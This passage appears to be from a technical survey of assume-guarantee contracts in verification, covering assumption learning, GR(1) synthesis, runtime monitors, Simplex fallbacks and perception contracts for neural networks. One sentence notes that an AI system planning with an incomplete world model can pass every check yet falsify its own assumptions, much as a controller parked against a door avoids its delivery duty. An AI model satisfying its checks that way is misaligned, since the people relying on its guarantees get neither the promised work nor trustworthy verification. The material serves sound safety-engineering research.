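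The first candidate forbids "output" altogether and allows the other two actions in any order. It fails the component check because Input can accept an item, send it, receive an acknowledgement although nothing has been output, and then accept a second item. The second candidate therefore forbids an acknowledgement immediately after a send. It passes both checks, so the property holds.

This candidate still wrongly forbids "send, send, output". Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement in between, so the sequence can do no harm. The mistake doesn't matter until someone replaces Output with a version that can accept several items before it outputs one. The environment check then fails on this sequence. The model checker runs Input on it and finds no violation, and two candidates later the loop reaches the weakest assumption, which passes both checks.

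The loop always ends, because each candidate has more states than the last. If the automaton for the weakest assumption has n states, L* produces at most n − 1 incorrect candidates. It makes at most on the order of kn² + n log m membership queries, where k is the number of different actions and m is the length of the longest counterexample. The loop often ends well before it reaches the weakest assumption, as it did with the original Output.

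On the K9 rover, with the condition checker as M₁ and the Executive as M₂, it needed four candidates.

| Candidate | States in the candidate | Check | States explored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Component | 5 | Too weak |
| 2 | 2 | Component | 268 | Too weak |
| 3 | 3 | Component | 235 | Too weak |
| 4 | 5 | Component | 464 | Passed |
| 4 | 5 | Environment | 32 | Failed, with a real violation |

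Checking the whole system directly explored 3,630 states, about eight times as many as the largest check in the loop. But the loop took 8.639 s and the direct check 0.535 s. Cobleigh and colleagues argued that the saving in memory matters more, since model checkers are usually limited by the number of states they have to store.

The property in this test is worded the same as the one the Executive's design satisfied in 2002, but this time it failed. The 2002 model of the checker included the locks, and the 2003 description doesn't mention them, which may explain the difference. If so, the result depended on where the researchers drew the component's boundary.

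The method can also be used when M₂ doesn't exist yet. A set of test sequences, designed to expose any difference between the candidate and the weakest assumption, then replaces the environment check. If memory runs out, the latest candidate still gives the engineer a rough idea of what the component needs, but it may be too weak or too strong, so a proof can't rely on it.

Like the formula for composing contracts, these algorithms can't produce a condition on anything that the model leaves out, such as tyre wear.

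### Whether dividing a system saves effort

One rover example is weak evidence about other systems. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested the approach on a set of systems and properties, trying every way of dividing each system into two parts. A system of ten tasks can be divided in 2⁹ − 1 = 511 ways, so an engineer would normally try only a few. Trying them all ruled out a badly chosen division as the explanation for a poor result. They used two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA (NASA's researchers had used LTSA for the rover), and increased the number of repeated tasks in each system to see how the divisions performed as the system grew.

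The divided method could verify a larger system than the direct method in only a few cases, and even then the system was only a few sizes larger. In a preliminary version of the study, Cobleigh and Avrunin, again with Clarke, wrote that the result "raises doubts about the usefulness" of assume-guarantee reasoning. Cobleigh had helped invent the learning method, so he had no obvious reason to understate its benefits.

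Other researchers obtained better results by changing parts of the method:

- Alur, Madhusudan and Nam (2005) built L* into the model checker NuSMV, which represents sets of states by formulas instead of listing them. They reported significant savings.
- Nam and Alur, in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, also had a program choose how to divide the system.
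- Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and Cobleigh (2008) had the program learn which actions the assumption needs to mention, starting from a small set. An assumption that mentions fewer actions can be much smaller.
- Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou, in *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, did without L*. Their program starts from a simplified version of M₂ and adds detail where a check fails. The resulting assumption need not be deterministic, so it can have fewer states.

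These successes show that the method can be worth using, but the developers of each improvement tested it themselves. The 2008 study is better evidence of what an engineer should expect from an arbitrary system, at least with the original form of the method.

The study measured whether dividing a system reduces the computation needed to verify it when the whole system is available. A carmaker that buys its sensor and its controller from different firms may never have complete models of both, so it needs an assumption for each part even if computing one takes sixteen times as long.

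### A contract for each part of an invariant

A model checker examines one finite system at a time, but the designers of a protocol usually want a proof for any number of computers. They look for an inductive invariant, a statement Inv about the system's state with three properties:

- Inv is true in every starting state.
- If Inv is true before a step, it is true after the step.
- Inv implies the safety property.

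By induction, the safety property then holds at all times. The hard part is finding Inv. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) uses contracts to divide the search.

The running example is a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol by which several databases either all carry out a transaction or all abandon it. Each database that is ready reports "prepared" to a manager. Once all have reported, the manager can order a commit. It can also order an abort, and a database that has not yet reported may abort by itself. The safety property is that no database has committed while another has aborted.

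This property is not an inductive invariant. It holds in a state where the manager has recorded every database as prepared but one has aborted, because no database has committed. But another database may commit in the next step, which would violate the property. This state never occurs in a real run, but Inv has to exclude it, so Inv must relate the manager's records to the state of every database. In a large protocol, every clause of Inv has to remain true after every kind of step that any part of the system can take.

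Dardik and Kang divide the system into components and give each one a contract. For each component, they then look for a local invariant that only that component's steps need to preserve. In the example, the manager can be one component and the databases the other. The following contracts would be enough.

- Manager: assume nothing. Guarantee that a commit order comes only after every database has reported "prepared", and that the manager never orders both a commit and an abort.
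- Databases: assume that the manager behaves in this way. Guarantee that no two databases disagree.

Proving the second contract does not require knowing the manager's internals. A commit implies that every database has reported. A database that has reported can no longer abort by itself, and the manager will not order an abort. When both components have local invariants, the conjunction of the two is an inductive invariant for the whole system.

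The method can use existing search programs to find the local invariants. Dardik and Kang tried it on two-phase commit and on a protocol that runs at the database company MongoDB. They write that no existing automatic method can handle the MongoDB protocol, but with theirs they found an invariant semi-automatically. This is more encouraging than the 2008 result, although it rests on two case studies and concerns a different kind of proof.

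The simplified protocol also assumes a perfect network, whereas messages in the original protocol can be delayed, lost or reordered. Neither the manager nor the databases can discharge the assumption of a perfect network.

### Building a controller from a contract

In reactive synthesis, the engineer supplies A and G, and a program constructs a controller whose traces all lie in G ∪ ¬A, or reports that no such controller exists. The program treats the task as a game in which, at each step, the environment chooses the inputs and the controller chooses the outputs. The controller wins if the whole trace satisfies "A implies G". Giannakopoulou and colleagues also describe the weakest assumption in terms of a game, as all the winning strategies of an environment that tries to keep the component out of its error state, whereas synthesis looks for a winning strategy for the controller.

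For temporal logic in general, synthesis can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Engineers therefore often use GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity (1), the restricted form in which Narter and colleagues wrote the contracts for their emergency-braking system. A GR(1) specification has the form

(φ_init ∧ □φ_inv ∧ □◊φ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◊φₘ) ⇒ (ψ_init ∧ □ψ_inv ∧ □◊ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ □◊ψₙ).

The symbol □ means "always" and ◊ means "eventually", so □◊ means "infinitely often". The left side is A and the right side is G, each with an initial condition, an invariant and liveness conditions. The formulas inside may refer to the current step and a fixed number of later ones, but cannot contain another "always" or "eventually". Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 that a program can solve such games in time proportional to the cube of the number of states.

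### A vehicle that parks against the door

Suppose the delivery vehicle brings parcels to a depot with a door that opens outwards. The vehicle can be at a waiting line, right against the door, or inside. An engineer writes this GR(1) contract.

| Part | Assumption about the door | Guarantee by the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | The door is closed | The vehicle is at the waiting line |
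| Invariant | The door stays closed while the vehicle stands against it | The vehicle enters only when the door is open |
| Liveness | The door opens again and again | The vehicle delivers a parcel again and again |

The engineer wants a controller that waits at the line, drives in when the door opens, delivers a parcel and comes back out for the next one. But a controller that drives up to the closed door and stays there also satisfies the contract. The door can never open again, so the liveness assumption is false and the contract requires no deliveries. The vehicle hasn't broken its own invariant either. A synthesis program may therefore return either controller.

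In the earlier example of vacuous satisfaction, the contract assumed that a delivery van could brake at 20 m/s², which was false whatever the software did. Here the assumption is reasonable. The door would have kept opening if the vehicle had stayed away from it.

Abadi and Lamport considered programs that benefit from a future failure of their assumption, but dismissed the possibility on the grounds that no program controls its environment well enough. A vehicle that blocks a door is a counterexample.

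A monitor would not help much. Even if the assumption had a time limit, such as "the door opens at least once an hour", the monitor would report a violation only after an hour. It would attribute the violation to the environment, so the depot would probably send someone to repair the door.

Safety assumptions can fail in the same way. A controller that brakes hard all day might overheat the brakes until they no longer reach 5 m/s². From then on, its contract would allow collisions.

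### Keeping controllers from breaking their assumptions

The simplest repair is to add a guarantee that the vehicle never stands against a closed door. This works only if the engineer has foreseen that behavior. Researchers have looked for remedies that don't depend on such foresight.

#### Restricting what the assumption may mention

An engineer can restrict A to variables that the controller does not set, so that no controller output can make A false. In the example, the engineer would have to remove the invariant about the vehicle's position, leaving only the assumptions that the door starts closed and opens again and again. In the model, the door keeps opening even with a vehicle parked against it, so a controller that parks the vehicle there fails to deliver although A holds, and the synthesis program rejects it.

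The original contract already fails the 2007 definition of compatibility by Benveniste and colleagues, because A contains no trace in which a vehicle stands against the door forever.

The restriction makes the model less accurate, since it allows a door to open through a solid vehicle. It also rules out useful assumptions about how the environment responds, such as "the door opens within a minute of the vehicle's signal", because the controller sets the signal. If deliveries depend on that response, the program may find no controller.

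#### Requiring that the environment can still meet A

*Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), by Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck, restricts the controller without changing the contract. The controller must be non-conflicting, meaning that at every point in a run, the environment can still satisfy its liveness assumptions while the controller carries on as programmed. The environment can't do this once a vehicle has parked against the door for good, so their algorithm will not produce a controller that parks there, and the engineer can keep the true statement that a blocked door stays closed.

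Their algorithm has four nested loops instead of the three in the standard algorithm for GR(1) games, but its worst-case running time grows at the same rate. Some contracts have a solution under the standard definition but not under theirs, because every controller that satisfies them does so by blocking the environment. An engineer would presumably rather learn that no acceptable controller exists than receive one that blocks the environment.

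The requirement is satisfied as long as the environment has some way to succeed, however inconvenient. Suppose the vehicle stands against the door for 59 minutes of every hour, backs away for one minute, and delivers if the door opens in that minute. The door can open again and again, so this controller is non-conflicting. But a door set to open once an hour by a timer might be blocked every time.

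#### Four goals for a controller

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Roderick Bloem and colleagues asked more broadly how a good controller should handle its assumptions. They proposed four goals, which would apply to the vehicle as follows.

- Be correct. If the door keeps opening, the vehicle keeps delivering.
- Don't be lazy. If an assumption fails, the vehicle still keeps as much of its guarantee as it can. With a jammed door, it can't deliver, but it still doesn't drive through.
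- Never give up. Even when the vehicle can't force a delivery, it stays in a position to make one if the door happens to open.
- Cooperate. The vehicle helps the door to open where it can, and at least keeps out of its way.

Parking against the door achieves only the first goal. The controller that leaves one free minute an hour also fails to cooperate, so these goals rule out more controllers than the 2019 requirement does.

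These goals do not specify an algorithm for meeting them. Bloem and colleagues reviewed the existing approaches and concluded that none met all the goals. An engineer also has to decide what "as much of its guarantee as it can" means when a vehicle can satisfy only one of two guarantees.

The three controllers compare as follows.

| Controller | "A implies G" | A mentions only the door | The door can always still open again | Cooperation |
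|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the line and delivers | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Blocks the door 59 minutes an hour | accepted | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Parks against the door for good | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |

In *Contracts of Reactivity*, Phan-Minh and Murray address laziness by building the reaction to failures into the contract. They give a procedure for synthesizing such contracts and the controllers that implement them, and simulate a controller for a GR(1) example. Someone still has to state which failures matter and what the controller should achieve after each one.

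#### Influence that the model leaves out

The emergency-braking contracts that Narter and colleagues published in 2026 show why the wording of a liveness assumption matters. The traffic signals can be "urgent", "warning" or clear. An earlier version of the system, by other researchers, assumed that "urgent" is off infinitely often and that "warning" is off infinitely often. Both conditions hold even if the two signals alternate forever, in which case the vehicle never gets a chance to move. Narter and colleagues replaced them with the stronger assumption that both signals are off at the same time infinitely often. They also wrote a target contract that requires the vehicle to reach at least 1.5 m/s infinitely often while both signals are off.

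The new assumption mentions only variables that the controller does not set, as the test requires. The signals and the distance to the obstacle are all inputs to the supervisor, the component that chooses the speed. On a real road, however, the distance depends on how the vehicle moves. Suppose the vehicle stops 8 m from a parked lorry. The contract requires the "urgent" signal at any distance up to 10 m and requires the supervisor to command a stop while that signal is on. The vehicle therefore stays at 8 m and the signal stays on for as long as the lorry is there, so the assumption that the road is clear again and again may never hold. The supervisor followed its contract, and stopping was the safe choice, but it helped make the supervisor's own assumption false.

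The contracts don't show this, because none of their equations connects the vehicle's speed to the next measured distance. One component predicts the remaining clearance from the speed, but the next measurement doesn't have to match the prediction. An engineer who added the missing equation would see that the assumption depends on the controller, and could then apply the 2019 requirement. Without the equation, a program that searches for controllers, or an AI system that selects plans using an incomplete world model, can pass all of these tests and still break its assumption through the part of the world the model leaves out.

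## Checking assumptions while the system runs, from 2006

Software on the delivery vehicle can check the braking assumption of a dry road during the trip and slow the vehicle if the road is wet. This check is useful because nobody can prove in advance that the road will be dry on a given afternoon. An engineer planning such a monitor needs to know which assumptions it can check, how early it can report a failure, and what the vehicle should do next.

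### Three verdicts

A monitor sees only the part of a run that has already happened. In 2006, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, defined three verdicts for this situation:

- True: every continuation of the run satisfies the property.
- False: no continuation satisfies it.
- Inconclusive: some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

The verdicts "true" and "false" are permanent. Suppose the vehicle's contract assumes that staff don't load it until its brake test has passed. If they load it first, the verdict is "false". If the test passes first, the verdict is "true" and monitoring can stop. Until either happens, the verdict is "inconclusive". A monitor with only two verdicts could not distinguish an assumption that can no longer fail from one that hasn't failed yet.

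Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* shows how a program can build the monitor from a temporal logic formula. The monitor is a small state machine that gives each verdict as soon as the record justifies it. In the worst case, its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but on a published collection of specifications from real projects, the number of states was about the same as the formula's length.

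For some formulas, no finite record can lead to "true" or "false". One example is the assumption that the depot door opens infinitely often, because after any record the door might keep opening forever or never open again. Of the 97 usable formulas in the collection, 43 were of this kind (the paper gives 44 in a later passage).

Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable if a definite verdict always remains possible. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are some others, such as "the pedestrian eventually leaves the crossing". A monitor can confirm this once the pedestrian has left, but it can report a failure only if the engineer adds a time limit.

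### Assumptions that a monitor cannot check

A monitor also depends on what the system measures. Suppose the vehicle's contract assumes that its sensor detects every obstacle at 20 m. If the sensor first detects an obstacle at 9 m, the software can infer that the sensor missed it earlier. If the sensor never detects the obstacle, the record looks the same as on an empty road until the vehicle hits it. A second sensor would help if the two don't miss the same obstacles.

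Claims about what would have happened are even harder to check. The braking assumption means that the vehicle would reach 5 m/s² if it braked hard now. While the vehicle cruises, a wet road and a dry road can produce identical records of speed, position and brake commands, so no program that reads only these records can tell the roads apart. The 2019 requirement that the door can still open also concerns futures that may never happen, so a monitor would need a model of the door to check it.

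In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) add that some properties take too long to evaluate while the machine is moving. Engineers therefore often monitor a substitute. A rain sensor could stand in for a brake test, but this assumes that rain predicts grip.

### How early the alarm has to come

Suppose the vehicle has the 20 m sensor and the road allows braking at only 2.5 m/s². From speed v, the vehicle needs 0.5v + v²/5 metres to stop, so it can stop within 20 m at speeds up to about 8.8 m/s.

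At 10 m/s the vehicle needs 25 m to stop. If the software detects the wet road only when it brakes for an obstacle, the vehicle has 15 m left when the brakes engage but needs 20 m. It hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 15) = 5 m/s.

To prevent this, the alarm has to come before the vehicle needs its full braking. With 20 m of detection, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s can stop if it can brake at 10²/(2 × 15), or about 3.3 m/s². An engineer could set the alarm at 4 m/s². If rain lowers the available braking by at most 0.1 m/s² every second, the braking takes at least about 6.7 s to fall from 4 to 3.3. Measuring every 5 s and reacting within 0.5 s is then fast enough, but measuring every 10 s isn't.

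This margin depends on a new assumption, that grip declines slowly. That assumption may be reasonable in rain, but a patch of ice removes the grip at once. The vehicle would have to detect the ice from a distance or drive slowly enough to cope with it.

The engineer can also reverse the default, so the vehicle drives at 8.8 m/s unless a recent measurement shows at least 4 m/s². If the monitor then stops reporting, deliveries take longer but the vehicle can still stop on the wet road.

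### A fallback and a switching rule

Control engineers already had an architecture for acting on such an alarm. Simplex, which Danbing Seto and colleagues described in 1998, pairs a controller that performs well but has no proof of safety with one simple enough to verify. A monitor switches to the verified controller when the unverified one is about to take the system outside the region where safety is assured.

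Zheng and colleagues base their 2026 research agenda on using this architecture for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models, large neural networks trained for many tasks. The fallback might be emergency braking for a car or hovering for a drone. They also describe shielding, in which a program blocks or alters individual unsafe actions and leaves the main controller in charge. Neither method requires proving the neural network correct, as long as the monitor, the intervention rule and the fallback are correct.

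The system must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a learned planner controls the vehicle's speed and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and a monitor checks it every 0.1 s. At 10 m/s, the vehicle could cover 1.01 m before the next check and reach 10.2 m/s. The fallback would then need 0.5 × 10.2 + 10.2²/(2 × 5), or about 15.5 m, to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback if the obstacle is closer than about 16.5 m, although the fallback needs only 15 m if it takes over at 10 m/s.

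For more complicated machines, a program can calculate the states the machine could reach in the near future and switch if any of them is unsafe. The program has to finish this calculation, called real-time reachability, before the next decision is due.

The 16.5 m rule assumes braking of 5 m/s². At 2.5 m/s² the same calculation gives about 26.9 m, which is beyond the sensor's range, so the vehicle also needs the grip monitor.

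### Deriving the check from the proof

The condition for the vehicle is easy to work out by hand because its model is one formula. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving such conditions automatically from larger models. Its example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank has a capacity of m litres and currently contains x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures x and chooses a net inflow f in litres per second. The model allows any f from −1 to (m − x)/ε, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X can prove that the level stays between 0 and m.

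The proof uses a logic with two kinds of statement about a model α:

- [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of α.
- ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run of α.

The safety proof is of the first kind. The monitor uses the second kind to check whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurements to the current ones. If no run does, the real tank has done something the model does not allow, and the proof no longer applies.

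ModelPlex turns this question into arithmetic that a computer can check quickly, along with a proof that the arithmetic is correct. If t is the time since the last measurement and x′ is the new level, the condition for the tank is:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x′ = x + f·t, x ≥ 0 and x′ ≥ 0.

Suppose the tank has a capacity of 10 litres and contains 9, and its level is measured every 2 s. The controller may choose an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.4, the level should be 9.8 litres after 2 s. A reading of 9.95 would fail the check and trigger the fallback, although the tank has not overflowed.

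The monitor can check f before the valve moves, so it can block an unsafe command, but it can check x′ only afterwards. According to Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), Simplex monitors check the safety of control decisions, while ModelPlex monitors also check the rest of the model. ModelPlex also derives its monitors from the verified model and proves them correct.

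Real meters are inexact. If each reading can be off by 0.05 litres, anything from 9.7 to 9.9 litres fits the model, so a small leak could go unnoticed. Mitsch and Platzer's *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that the monitor can only partly observe.

The tank also needs a margin. Suppose the inlet valve sticks open and lets in 1 litre per second. A tank containing 9 litres would overflow after 1 s, before the next measurement. To prevent this, the tank must contain at most 8 litres at every measurement. Mitsch and Platzer point out that nobody can calculate this margin without a limit on how far reality may depart from the model. Without a limit, their monitors still detect deviations when they take measurements, but the fallback can only reduce the damage.

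A later tool, VeriPhy, produces verified controller programs from verified models. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes how Rose Bohrer and colleagues combined KeYmaera X with Isabelle/HOL, another theorem prover, which checks the computer arithmetic. They also built a verified checker for KeYmaera X's proofs, so users have less software to trust.

### Several guarantees instead of one

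A vehicle on a wet road can still guarantee safe driving at a lower speed. In the early 2010s, Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, developed conditional safety certificates, which contain several guarantees for different conditions. They had in mind machines whose parts are first connected in the field, such as a tractor and another maker's implement. Engineers write and review the guarantees in advance and attach conditions to each. Each condition refers either to guarantees by other machines or to evidence that the system collects while it runs. The machines evaluate the conditions themselves and use the best guarantee available.

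A certificate for the delivery vehicle could contain the following guarantees that it stops before any stationary obstacle.

| Braking reaches at least | Detection distance is at least | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 15 m | 10 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | 8.8 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 7.5 m | 5 m/s |
| no condition | no condition | 0 (the vehicle stays parked) |

An engineer has to compare the manual with the vehicle when using a safety element out of context. Here, software makes the comparison each time the conditions change. But it can choose only among combinations that the engineers foresaw, and each condition needs a monitor or a guarantee from another machine.

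A conjunction of plain contracts can't switch guarantees during a run, because each assumption covers the whole run. If a contract assumes a dry road, rain at 5 p.m. would void its guarantee even for that morning.

Phan-Minh and Murray give the example of a car park run by robot valets. If one customer's car runs out of fuel, the assumption about how fast the valets can work becomes false, and the contract allows every other valet to abandon its customers too. The promised waiting time is also long, because it must allow for the slowest valet.

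Reactive contracts let assumptions change during a run. A reactive contract contains a set of assumptions and a set of guarantees. It also lists the sequences of changes that may occur, such as "dry, then wet", and the guarantee that applies at each stage. The first state under each assumption must show which assumption now applies, so that the system can react accordingly.

They tested the idea in a simulation of two robots on three islands connected by two bridges. One robot carries crates and the other supervises. One bridge can fail, and the other opens only while a robot holds down a button, which can also fail. The designers listed 72 situations and 7 goals. A program took about 40 minutes on a laptop to work out which goals were achievable in which situations, and about 3 seconds more to reduce the situations to 9 cases. In one example, the program's strategy for handling the failure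 of a particular button never let both robots be on the home island at once, presumably because they could get stuck there.

The definition requires the new guarantee to hold as soon as the assumption changes, but a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s can't meet a limit of 8.8 m/s the moment the road becomes wet. The designer could add an intermediate stage, for when the available braking is between 3.3 and 4 m/s², in which the vehicle only has to slow down. This again requires grip to decline slowly enough for the vehicle to slow down in time.

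### Combining uncertain monitors

Many monitors can give only a probability that an assumption holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine several of these probabilities to estimate how likely the system is to be safe. They first prove safety under explicit assumptions and build a monitor for each one. They then calibrate each monitor on recorded runs, so that when it reports 80%, its assumption holds about 80% of the time.

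If safety requires two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine their probabilities is to multiply them. A weighted average can mislead. If one monitor reports a 100% probability that the sensor works and another reports a 0% probability that the brakes work, an equally weighted average gives 50%, while the product gives 0%.

The product is correct only if failures are independent. If failures share a cause, the product underestimates the chance that two required assumptions both hold, which is a safe error. But when the system needs only one of two redundant sensors, assuming independence overestimates the chance that at least one works. If each sensor works 90% of the time, that chance is 99% when they fail independently but only 90% when the same fog blinds both.

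Ruchkin and colleagues also prove limits on the error, but only for two assumptions and under further simplifying conditions. Even if both monitors are perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees only that when the product of their confidences is x, the true probability is at least x². A reported confidence of 90% could mean a true probability of 81%, and 50% could mean 25%.

They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. An underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, and the hill was sometimes steeper than the verified model allowed. An underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would get stuck. They ran the car simulation 2,002 times and the underwater vehicle simulation 194 times.

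In the table, "ranking" is the probability that a monitor gives a safe case a higher score than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The predictions are grouped into ten confidence ranges, and "overconfidence" is the largest amount by which the average confidence in any range exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

| Method | Car: ranking | Car: overconfidence | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: overconfidence |
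|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the starting or current state alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Monitor of the model's fit alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, but in some confidence range it still overstated safety by 18 percentage points. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate need recordings of both monitors together, so teams can't develop the monitors entirely separately.

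The researchers then recalibrated the monitors to be more cautious. This removed the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but barely changed it for the car, where the worst errors were in predictions above 90%. A switching rule would rely on those predictions to leave the main controller in charge. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning rather than as the "final arbiter of safety".

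Calibration also assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones. A monitor calibrated only in summer may be badly wrong about ice, much as a learned perception system can fail on images unlike its training data.

### What the fallback assumes

A fallback needs a contract too. Emergency braking assumes that the brakes work, that the road provides enough grip, and that stopping is safe, which it isn't on a railway crossing. A fallback that closes the tank's inlet valve is useless if the valve has stuck open. A drain that removes 1 litre per second would then hold the level steady, but only if the drain is clear.

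Engineers can test some of these assumptions before the system needs the fallback, for instance by running the drain once a week. They should also check whether the fault that triggers the fallback could disable it. On Ariane 5, the backup unit had already shut down for the same reason as the active one.

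## Contracts for components that learn from data, from 2018

Emergency braking helps only if the vehicle notices the obstacle. Many vehicles detect obstacles with a camera and a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example images instead of rules that an engineer wrote. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Corina Păsăreanu, Divya Gopinath and Huafeng Yu proposed giving such networks contracts and combining these with those of the other parts. The hard part is deciding what the network's contract should guarantee.

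### What the controller needs from the camera

Nobody can define in terms of pixels what a lane or a pedestrian looks like, so nobody can write a specification for "sees correctly". The requirement on the whole vehicle is much easier to state, for example that it stays in its lane. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, therefore work backwards from that requirement to what the network must deliver. They describe the vehicle with four functions:

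- The camera produces an image p = s(x, e), where x is the vehicle's true state and e is the environment, such as the lighting and the road surface.
- The network turns the image into an estimate z = h(p), such as the distance from the centre of the lane.
- The controller chooses an action u = g(z).
- The vehicle moves to its next state x′ = f(x, u).

Engineers can write down g and f. They can't write down s, because nobody knows exactly how wet asphalt or low light changes an image. Hsieh and colleagues replace the camera and the network together with a function M, which gives a set of possible estimates for each state and environment. M has to meet two conditions:

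- Coverage: the network's actual estimate h(s(x, e)) always lies in M(x, e).
- Safety: for some set I of safe states, if x is in I and z is any estimate in M(x, e), then the next state f(x, g(z)) is also in I.

If both conditions hold and the vehicle starts in I, it stays in I by induction. A program can prove the safety condition, because it concerns only the controller and the vehicle's motion. Only tests can support the coverage condition, which concerns the camera, the network and the world. Such a function is the network's guarantee and the controller's assumption, and Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) call it a perception contract.

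The permitted error can depend on the true state. Suppose the delivery vehicle travels at 10 m/s, estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle every 0.1 s, and brakes to a standstill once an estimate is 20 m or less. It needs 15 m to stop and moves 1 m between estimates, so it makes exactly one estimate at a true distance of at least 15 m and less than 16 m. If the network overestimates the distance by at most 4 m there, that estimate is below 20 m and the vehicle brakes in time. At 60 m, no error can cause a collision, because an overestimate changes nothing and a large underestimate only makes the vehicle stop too early. A network's average error over all distances doesn't show whether it meets this contract.

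### Building the contract from data

Hsieh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated electric car that follows its lane using a network called LaneNet. The car starts within 1.2 m of the centre of the lane and must never be more than 2 m from it. The method constructs M in four steps:

1. Divide the safe states into regions.
2. In each region, compare the network's estimates with the true values and fit a linear formula that predicts the typical estimate. This captures any systematic bias, such as a tendency to place the car too far left.
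3. Calculate how far an estimate can be from the typical one before the controller's response could take the car out of I. Set the permitted radius just below that distance.
4. Insert M into the program code of the controller and the model of the car, and check the combination with CBMC, a verification tool for programs in the language C.

Step 3 makes the contract safe whatever the network does. The set of all estimates that keep the car in I is a weakest assumption for a single step, much like those NASA's researchers computed in 2002. Hsieh and colleagues use a ball inside that set because people can read and check its centre and radius.

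In some conditions, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell inside the ball, but in other parts of the state space the match was poor. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading such a percentage as the probability that the car is safe. Their tests sampled states and environments uniformly, but conditions on real roads aren't uniformly distributed. Also, one estimate outside the ball may not take the car out of its lane, while a single drive involves thousands of estimates. The journal version is *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*.

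Later work automated more of the construction and applied it to other machines. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga and colleagues synthesized contracts for a lane-tracking car and a farm robot that follows crop rows. They report that the contracts also held up well on images collected while the systems were running. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Its algorithm searches for the conditions under which the contract holds, and identified a low sun as a possible cause of violations. An airport could therefore check the sun's height before allowing an automatic landing.

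Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, extend perception contracts from staying in a safe set to approaching a target. They require a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks as the system approaches its target, to keep shrinking for every estimate the contract permits. They then search for the range of lighting and other conditions in which the network meets the contract.

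A controller using such a contract while driving knows the estimate but not the true state, so it has to work backwards from the estimate to the possible true states. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes contracts that give the possible error for each estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from an ordinary perception contract and computes all the true states that could have produced the estimate. If the delivery vehicle's network is never wrong by more than 4 m and reports 20 m, the obstacle is between 16 and 24 m away, and a cautious controller would act as if it were 16 m away.

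### Replacing a network with probabilities

Most networks occasionally make errors larger than any useful bound would allow. One response is to work out how likely the whole system is to fail. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this in 2023 for TaxiNet, a network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway by estimating its position and heading from camera images.

One study left the network out and used a program to generate the weakest assumption about the network's sequence of outputs that would keep the aircraft safe. Another, *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. The table came from confusion matrices, which count how often the network reports each possible answer for each true answer in a set of test images. A program could then calculate the probability that the aircraft would violate a safety property.

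The delivery vehicle could use the same method. If its network reports "far" for 20 of 1,000 test images that show a near obstacle, the model gives this mistake a probability of 2%. The rest of the calculation can be exact, but its result depends on those 1,000 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals, which account for the limited number of images but not for conditions missing from them, such as dusk if every image was taken at noon.

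### Contracts that hold with a probability

A probabilistic contract adds a probability p to the pair (A, G) and requires a random run to satisfy "A implies G" with probability at least p. This requires a probability distribution over runs, which ordinary contracts don't need.

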